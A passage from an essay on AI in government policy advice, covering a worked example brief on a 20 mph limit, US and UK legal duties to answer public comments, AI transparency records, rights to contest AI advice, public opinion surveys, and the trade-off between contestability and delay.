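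Advisers should apply the same rule to supporters, who may claim that a lower limit always halves deaths. They should also name their sources, because experts are sometimes confidently wrong, as most economists were about cheap imports and American jobs. Some complaints of false balance are really objections to hearing about other people's values. One participant in the study by Stray and colleagues wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". But the issue does have two sides, because whether parents should be able to spend public money on private schools is partly a question of values.

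### A brief on a 20 mph limit

Suppose a transport minister wants to make 20 mph the default on residential streets and has received 5,000 letters. An official could prepare an Overton-style brief, with precautions borrowed from George:

1. An official who will not have to deliver the limit asks the model, "What should the government do about speed on residential streets, and who should decide?" The question doesn't mention the minister's plan.
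2. The model lists the positions it finds in the letters and in published research, with links to the passages that support each one.
3. For each position, someone who really holds it edits the case until she would be willing to sign it.
4. An analyst checks the factual claims and looks up who paid for any campaigns.
5. The official puts the brief together and records what she left out.

The brief might begin with the main positions. (All the figures that follow are invented.)

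| Position | Main reason | What it depends on | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph by default, with exceptions | Families shouldn't have to prove that their street is dangerous before drivers slow down | Whether drivers obey the limit | People who drive for a living |
| Councils choose which streets should be 20 mph | Government should restrict people only where it can show a danger, and councils know their streets | Whether councils have the money and staff to assess them | Residents of places where the council does nothing |
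| Keep 30 mph and rebuild dangerous places | Bad road layout causes collisions that a lower limit won't prevent | How many injuries happen at a small number of places | Taxpayers, and people hurt before the work is finished |

The rest of the brief would cover what doesn't fit in the table:

- **Errors.** 400 opponents say that no research links lower limits to fewer casualties, and 250 supporters say that such limits always halve deaths. Both claims are false.
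- **Doubts.** Forecasts of injuries prevented range from 200 to 900 a year, mainly because nobody knows how far drivers will slow down without enforcement.
- **Money.** A haulage association paid for a campaign that produced 900 of the letters against the limit, and a camera manufacturer funds a group that supports it. Their arguments still need answers.
- **Complaints about the process.** 600 people say that nobody consulted them. None of the three positions would satisfy them, but local hearings might.
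- **Rare reasons.** Four shopkeepers describe the same blind junction. Two community nurses say they would have to drop a patient from each evening round. The brief quotes all six letters, because any of them could be a reason to change the plan.
- **Choices for the minister.** How much delay is acceptable to prevent a serious injury? Should the people who want a lower limit on a street have to make the case for it, or the people who want an exception? Should councils have the last word?

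This brief makes no recommendation, but the minister can still ask for one. She can also choose the default limit, as she already intended, and pay for an extra nurse and a new junction. With this brief, though, she can't mistake the councils' claim that they should decide for a complaint about delivery, or the haulage association's letters for 900 independent opinions.

Steps 3 and 4 need people and would take days, while a chatbot could write a one-sided brief in a minute. The official might also have trouble finding a champion for an unpopular position, or pick a poor one. The hardest moment will probably be when the minister's office asks for a shorter version. The table will stay in because it looks like the important part, and the letters about the junction will be easiest to cut because only four people wrote them.

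## Rules for disclosing and contesting AI policy advice

If the minister's office cuts the four letters about the junction from the brief, the shopkeepers who wrote them will probably never find out, because governments rarely publish briefs. Policy advice therefore has low contestability, which is the practical ability of affected people to see, challenge and change a decision or the analysis behind it. Their main protection, which predates AI, is that the law in some countries requires officials to give reasons for a policy and answer people who object to it.

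### The duty to answer comments

American law places an unusually demanding duty on agencies. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency making a rule usually has to publish a proposal, invite comments, consider them and explain its final choice. Courts also expect it to respond to every significant comment, roughly meaning one that would call for a change to the rule if it were true. The number of people who make the point doesn't matter, so an agency could have to answer a single shopkeeper who described a dangerous junction but not 10,000 people who wrote only that they hated the plan.

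This duty nearly bans treating opposition as obstruction, because the agency has to consider whether an objection could change its decision. But it protects objections about facts better than objections about values. If someone writes that the government has no business inspecting pets, the agency can reply that Congress gave it the power to inspect them, and a court will normally accept that.

An agency that let AI sort its comments could break the law in several ways:

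- The tool files a significant comment under the wrong heading, so nobody answers it.
- Officials rely on a slanted summary. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, cite a federal appeals court's warning that depending on "severely skewed staff summaries" may breach the duty to consider comments. They think language models could produce such summaries too.
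- The tool takes account of something Congress did not want the agency to consider, or misses an important part of the problem. Arvind Salem warns in The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026) that an agency can't know which factors a model has weighed, and that vendors' licences often hide the data they trained it on.

An agency's failure to answer a comment is the easiest breach to prove, because anyone can compare the comment with the published reply. The public can't see the other breaches. Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, therefore expect courts to pay little attention to AI. A court is unlikely to ask how the agency wrote a final rule that rests on evidence, responds to the important comments and makes sense. It will strike down a rule that ignores key evidence, whether or not the agency used AI.

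This prediction is plausible, but it means an agency can usually win with good replies to objections that nobody considered. Chemnick (2025) reported in *How EPA could use AI in the endangerment repeal* that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has said it may use AI to help it read and respond to comments on some rules.

Courts sometimes examine whether an agency's stated reasons are its real ones. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Trump administration's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census, calling it "contrived", after evidence from inside the government contradicted it. An official's prompts could provide the same kind of evidence. If an official had asked an AI for "the best case for repeal, whatever the comments say", the agency would find it hard to defend that request in court.

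In May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the government had acted unlawfully when it cancelled more than 1,400 humanities grants, some of which staff had selected with ChatGPT. She called this "a textbook example of unconstitutional viewpoint discrimination", according to PBS's *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*. When the government argued that ChatGPT had made the decisions, she replied that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument", IBTimes UK's *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants* reported. The case concerned grants and free speech, so it doesn't settle what agencies may do when they write rules, but it will make it harder for officials to blame the software.

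Evidence of this kind may not last long enough to reach a court. Under its 2026 policy, the U.S. Department of Transportation destroys AI prompts and outputs after seven days unless they count as records and staff have moved them into official files. Rules often take more than a year to make, so if a drafter asked Gemini for the strongest rebuttal to a safety group and didn't think the exchange was worth filing, it would be gone long before anyone could sue. The policy also requires a qualified employee to check any AI results that go into a final document, so someone would be responsible for the text, though perhaps not for the prompt that produced it.

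British law has no general duty to consult, but a government that does consult must do it fairly and consider the responses conscientiously. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court ruled against Haringey, a London borough that had consulted residents about reducing council tax relief for poorer households. The council had given the impression that the cut was unavoidable, when it could have raised the tax or used its reserves. The court did not make Haringey repeat the consultation, so the cut stayed in place. An AI tool that drafts a consultation paper from an official's goal could easily leave out the alternatives, as Haringey did.

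### What Ascher and Lewis would require

Ascher and Lewis think existing American law already demands more than a well-written rule. They imagine an agency that lets a model choose a policy, justify it and rebut the comments while staff merely approve the results. In their view, the law sets at least four minimum standards that such an agency would risk breaching:

- **Explaining the tool.** Agencies have long had to defend the mathematical models behind their rules. By the same logic, an agency should explain why it chose a language model, how it prompted the model, how it checked the results and why it trusts them.
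- **Thinking the problem through.** The law expects officials to work out their own reasons, so they can't just adopt a model's.
- **Reading comments independently.** Officials need to make some effort to consider comments apart from the model's account of them.
- **Keeping an open mind.** Officials must not prejudge the result completely.

The open-mind standard is hard to enforce against people. A challenger has to show that an official had an "unalterably closed mind", and Ascher and Lewis know of no case where one has succeeded. They argue that AI might change this, because an agency could give a model a prompt so narrow that its output could never acknowledge a valid point in a comment. The prompt would also be much better evidence than a guess about what an official was thinking. But a narrow prompt doesn't make the official closed-minded. If she asks one model for the best case for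 a rule and another for the best case against it, then reads the comments herself, she may be more open-minded than a colleague who never uses AI.

Ascher and Lewis's four standards would expose a workflow like SweetREX's, in which officials would have had minutes to handle 100,000 comments. The standards are much less clear about ordinary cases, such as a tired lawyer who reads an AI summary and a sample of the letters. Ascher and Lewis say they leave such cases for later. Jones and Ünel offer a useful rule of thumb. An agency is probably safer if the model sets out three options with their drawbacks and officials choose one than if officials accept a single option the model proposes.

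### Putting trade-offs on the record

Caputo (2026) makes a more ambitious proposal in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*. He argues that American government has faced a dilemma since it began regulating railways in 1887. It needs experts to deal with complicated problems, but courts, Congress and the public can't follow what the experts do. Judges responded by checking procedures instead of substance, and the procedures multiplied. The EPA recently took three years to change one number, its limit for fine particles in the air. It had to process 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble.

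Caputo thinks AI could help people outside an agency understand its decisions, but how much it can help depends on the decision. Deciding whether someone qualifies for a benefit mostly means matching facts to rules, so AI could do much of the work. In technical rulemaking, AI can make a huge record easier to search and explain, though it can't remove scientific uncertainty. Other decisions are choices between values, such as how much drug safety to give up so that patients get treatment sooner. AI can show what is at stake and who would win or lose, but it can't make the choice legitimate, because that takes a democratic decision. Caputo calls it "values laundering" when an agency pretends otherwise.

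For example, a tool that gave only the net benefit of the road charge discussed earlier would hide the choice of weights from the councillors who ought to make it.

To make such choices visible, Caputo wants agencies to describe in the official record how they set any value-laden parameters. He would also add a "Model and System Dossier" covering, among other things:

- what the AI system does, whether staff may overrule it and whether they actually do;
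- what the agency knows about its training data;
- how well it performs, including for different groups of people;
- how it has failed in tests, and how the agency will monitor it;
- how it has changed, and which official is responsible for it;
- what the vendor refuses to disclose, and why.

If an agency had its system properly audited, judges would presume that the technical parts of its decision were reasonable unless a challenger found a specific flaw. The agency would have to announce any update that significantly changed the system's results and explain the likely effects.

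Recording how often staff overrule a system would be especially valuable because it would help show whether they really review its advice. But Caputo's list doesn't specifically include the prompts for each policy, so his dossier would work best alongside the explanation that Ascher and Lewis want. The reward for audits could also backfire. An auditor can test whether software correctly labels comments about cost, but not whether a cost is "undue". If judges trust only the technical parts, agencies will have a reason to describe value judgements as technical, and judges will have to separate the two.

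### Who decides what is neutral?

The federal government has also tried to control the models themselves. In July 2025 President Trump signed "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", an order which says that "ideological biases or social agendas" built into models can distort their output, as Skerry quotes it. The order tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful, admit uncertainty, and are neutral and nonpartisan. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to write these requirements into contracts and what documents to request from vendors.

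A government has good reasons to want this. Like any buyer, it has to choose some standard. Its officials may not notice a slant in a model they use every day, and the first principle could discourage a model from treating a false claim as just another perspective.

The objection is that the state ends up defining neutrality to suit itself. The order's one example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, which it says includes ideas such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Many of the government's opponents hold these ideas. A vendor that wanted to keep its contracts might train a model to avoid them, and an official who asked why civil rights groups opposed a rule could then get a poor account of their reasons. A future president could do the same to religious or free-market ideas. Skerry goes further and calls the order a "bogus attempt" to legitimise Grok, the model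 from Elon Musk's company. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen told the panel covered by Government Executive that he worried about Grok because some of its answers had matched Musk's opinions.

Nothing in the order's wording proves Skerry's accusation about motive. A more important gap for policy advice is that the order forbids developers to deliberately build ideological judgements into a model's answers but exempts judgements the user asks for. An official can therefore use a model that meets both principles and tell it to treat every regulation as a burden or every critic as a lobbyist.

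It would be better to let people check whether a model is neutral. An agency could publish the test questions, the model's answers and how people on each side rated them, as in the experiments on balanced approval. The agency's opponents could then point to a specific answer they thought unfair instead of arguing about the word "woke".

### Britain's transparency records

Britain has concentrated on disclosure. Under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, introduced in 2021 and compulsory for central departments since 2024, public bodies should publish a record of any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. Each record has a short summary of what the tool does and a longer section on who owns it, how staff use it, which model and data it relies on, what could go wrong and how people can appeal.

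Departments were slow to comply. They had published only 33 records by January 2025, according to the Public Accounts Committee. But the records can be informative. Without the Parlex record, few people would know that the tool can miss a politician's tone, or that teams drafting bills use it.

A record describes a tool, though, while the risk examined here usually arises in the way somebody uses it. The standard doesn't require a department to publish:

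- the instructions an official gave the tool, including the goal;
- the list of themes for a particular consultation, or what officials removed from it;
- the briefs and summaries that the tool produced;
- whether any objection changed the policy.

If one official asked a tool "What have we got wrong?" and another asked it "How do we get this through?", the public record would be the same for both. The standard could easily not cover a general chatbot that someone uses to draft a single brief.

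Governments have a good reason to keep some of their exchanges with AI advisers private. Freedom of information laws in both Britain and the United States protect advice that officials give before a decision, so that they can be frank. An official who knew that journalists would read her prompts might stop asking for the best arguments against the minister's plan, even though she ought to ask for them. In 2025 *New Scientist* used Britain's law to get the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. The disclosure did little apparent harm, but ministers may now be more careful about which tools they use for such questions.

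A sensible compromise would be to publish the prompts and theme lists used in any AI analysis of public responses, since the public supplied the material, and to keep other prompts on file until the deadline for legal challenges has passed. Officials could still explore ideas in private, and a court with good reason could see what they had asked the AI.

### Who can challenge advice

Publishing information doesn't give anyone the power to act on it. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes visibility, which lets a state know what AI it runs, from contestability, which lets an affected person challenge a decision and have it corrected. The study draws on 49 documents from 19 American states and interviews with nine members of North Carolina's AI council. North Carolina tells its agencies to notify people who may be affected by AI, but the same document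 includes a disclaimer that it creates no enforceable right. Federal policy has moved in a similar direction. Agencies have had to list their AI uses since 2020. A 2024 memorandum added a duty to tell people about AI and let them opt out, but its 2025 replacement dropped both while keeping the lists and a right of appeal.

Disclosure of government AI use is itself incomplete. American agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in their latest inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact, according to Caputo. The EPA refused to release its impact assessments for high-impact tools, and two groups appealed in September 2026, according to PEER's *Groups Appeal EPA’s Refusal to Release Impact Assessments for High-Impact Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

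Rights of appeal mostly suit decisions about one person. The Regulatory Review describes how software that assessed disabled patients in Arkansas cut an amputee's home care because he had no "foot problems". He could point to the mistake, and it clearly harmed him. European data protection law likewise gives people a right to contest some fully automated decisions about them. Policy advice doesn't fit this model, because it concerns everybody, a minister makes the decision, and the advice may be only one of her reasons. An American court will usually hear a challenge to a final rule, but not to the advice behind it.

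Researchers have looked for ways to build disagreement into AI systems instead of relying on appeals. In 2022, Kars Alfrink and colleagues at Delft University of Technology published a framework for "contestable AI by design". It combines software features, such as explanations and a way to request human review, with working practices, such as involving people who disagree during development and letting outsiders inspect the system. They later showed 17 civil servants a video about an imaginary city that let residents challenge its camera cars. The officials worried about who would take part, how the process would fit with existing democratic bodies and whether cities had enough skilled staff. Their worry about participation is well founded, because the people who attend planning meetings often don't represent residents as a whole.

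The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt made a more radical proposal, called agonistic machine learning. Every system that learns from data depends on choices about what to record and what to predict, and other choices would produce different results. She argued that governments and companies should therefore explore other ways of modelling the same people or events, and let those affected take part. Like Mouffe, she wanted conflict between rival accounts to remain visible instead of letting one pass as the truth.

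For the 20 mph limit, this could mean letting supporters and opponents each draw up a list of themes. The same software would sort all the letters once under each list, and the council would publish both results. If one list had a heading for "councils should decide" and the other put those letters under "concerns about implementation", everyone could see how the choice of headings had affected the results. A second run would cost very little, but the council would have to choose who spoke for each side, and the shopkeepers might belong to neither.

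The council could also involve people like them more simply, by sending each person the themes the software assigned to her letter and asking whether it missed anything. If 5,000 people wrote and one in 20 replied, staff would have 250 letters to check, probably including many of the unusual ones. A right to correct the record of one's own letter is modest and easy to use without a lawyer.

People who never wrote in also need someone to look after their interests, and members of parliament and public auditors can do this better than individuals can. A parliamentary committee could ask the same model the department's question with the opposite goal, then ask the minister about the differences between the two answers.

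### What people will accept

Governments can't assume that the public wants any of this technology. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm?*, surveyed people in Britain and Japan in November 2024. They asked people to rate their support, from 1 ("do not support at all") to 5 ("support completely"), for AI helping members of parliament make better decisions, and for AI or robots making decisions for politicians.

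| | Britain (990 people) | Japan (2,117 people) |
|---|---|---|
| AI helping members of parliament | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| AI or robots deciding | 1.40 | 2.21 |

Almost half of the British respondents gave the lowest score even to AI that only helped politicians, although the question described the decisions as "better". In both countries, people who trusted the government were more willing to accept such help. British graduates were more favourable than others to AI that assists politicians but less favourable to AI that replaces them. The averages exclude people who said they didn't know or skipped a question, so opinion may be less settled than it appears.

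Other surveys have found more enthusiasm. In 2021 IE University in Madrid reported that 51 per cent of Europeans would give some seats in parliament to an AI, though 69 per cent of the British respondents opposed this. Some people may have been expressing their opinion of politicians more than of AI. Neither survey asked about tools that sort letters or draft briefs, which people might find less alarming or might never have thought about.

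Pickering and colleagues describe an earlier British experiment in which people were more supportive of AI in public services if it was accurate and transparent and they could appeal. But a popular tool could still misrepresent a few people's objections, so public support is a poor substitute for checking its accuracy.

Much less is known about legislators. Pickering and colleagues note that nobody has systematically measured how much members of parliament use AI. In Japan, where the parliament until recently banned tablets from its chamber, senior legislators strongly criticised proposals to use AI in preparing parliamentary answers. The Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion, and critics objected that nobody had voted for ChatGPT. These are anecdotes, and legislators' views probably depend on whether the tool helps them or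 the ministers they question.

### Do more rights mean more delay?

The main argument against new rights to challenge AI advice is that the wrong people would use them. Olson's theory suggests that small groups with a lot at stake would make the most use of any new procedure. Suppose a 20 mph limit would cost a haulage association's members £500,000 a month. If a court case over the AI summary costs £200,000 and delays the limit by two months, the members come out £800,000 ahead even if they lose. The florist can't afford a lawyer, and during the delay a car that the limit would have slowed might hit a child.

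Even without AI, American agencies already more or less finish a rule before they ask for comments, because interest groups use the comment process mainly to preserve arguments for later lawsuits, according to Jones and Ünel. Extra procedures for disclosing and contesting AI advice could give officials another reason to settle everything in advance, and so make them listen less. AI also makes it easier to object. Skerry describes how Southern California's air pollution authority rejected a plan to phase out gas appliances after receiving more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against the plan.

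Caputo takes the objection seriously, since much of his article is about how procedure stifles government. He makes three replies. Agencies and courts will adopt AI through the procedures they already have, so a proposal has to work within them. Checking AI may also take less work per decision as its use grows, because an agency can audit a tool once and use the results for many decisions. And researchers may eventually be able to verify a system's goals, which would reduce the need for paperwork.

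The second reply is the most useful because it can be tested. Caputo says that his proposal fails if the cost of audits rises as fast as the complexity of the systems. An audit that cost £200,000 and covered 100 consultations would add only £2,000 to the cost of each. But much of the risk lies in the question, the themes and the goal, which somebody would have to check for each new policy, so the savings would be smaller than for a tool that processes benefit claims. The third reply is speculative, and people would still argue about whether a perfectly transparent model had the right goal.

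Much of the problem comes from letting a challenge stop the policy. A council could instead publish its draft summary two weeks before the decision, let anyone point out what was missing, and add the corrections. Objectors would have no right to halt the plan. Every policy would take two weeks longer, but nobody could extend the delay to two months, so the haulage association would have little to gain from an empty complaint. The shopkeepers would only have to email the council to say the summary had left out the junction. Courts would still deal with serious breaches, and they could often order the council to correct the analysis while the limit stayed in force.

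The council could also count identical letters to gauge how many people care, as Caputo suggests, without treating each as separate evidence. A campaign that sent 20,000 copies of one argument would then get one answer, as would the four shopkeepers.
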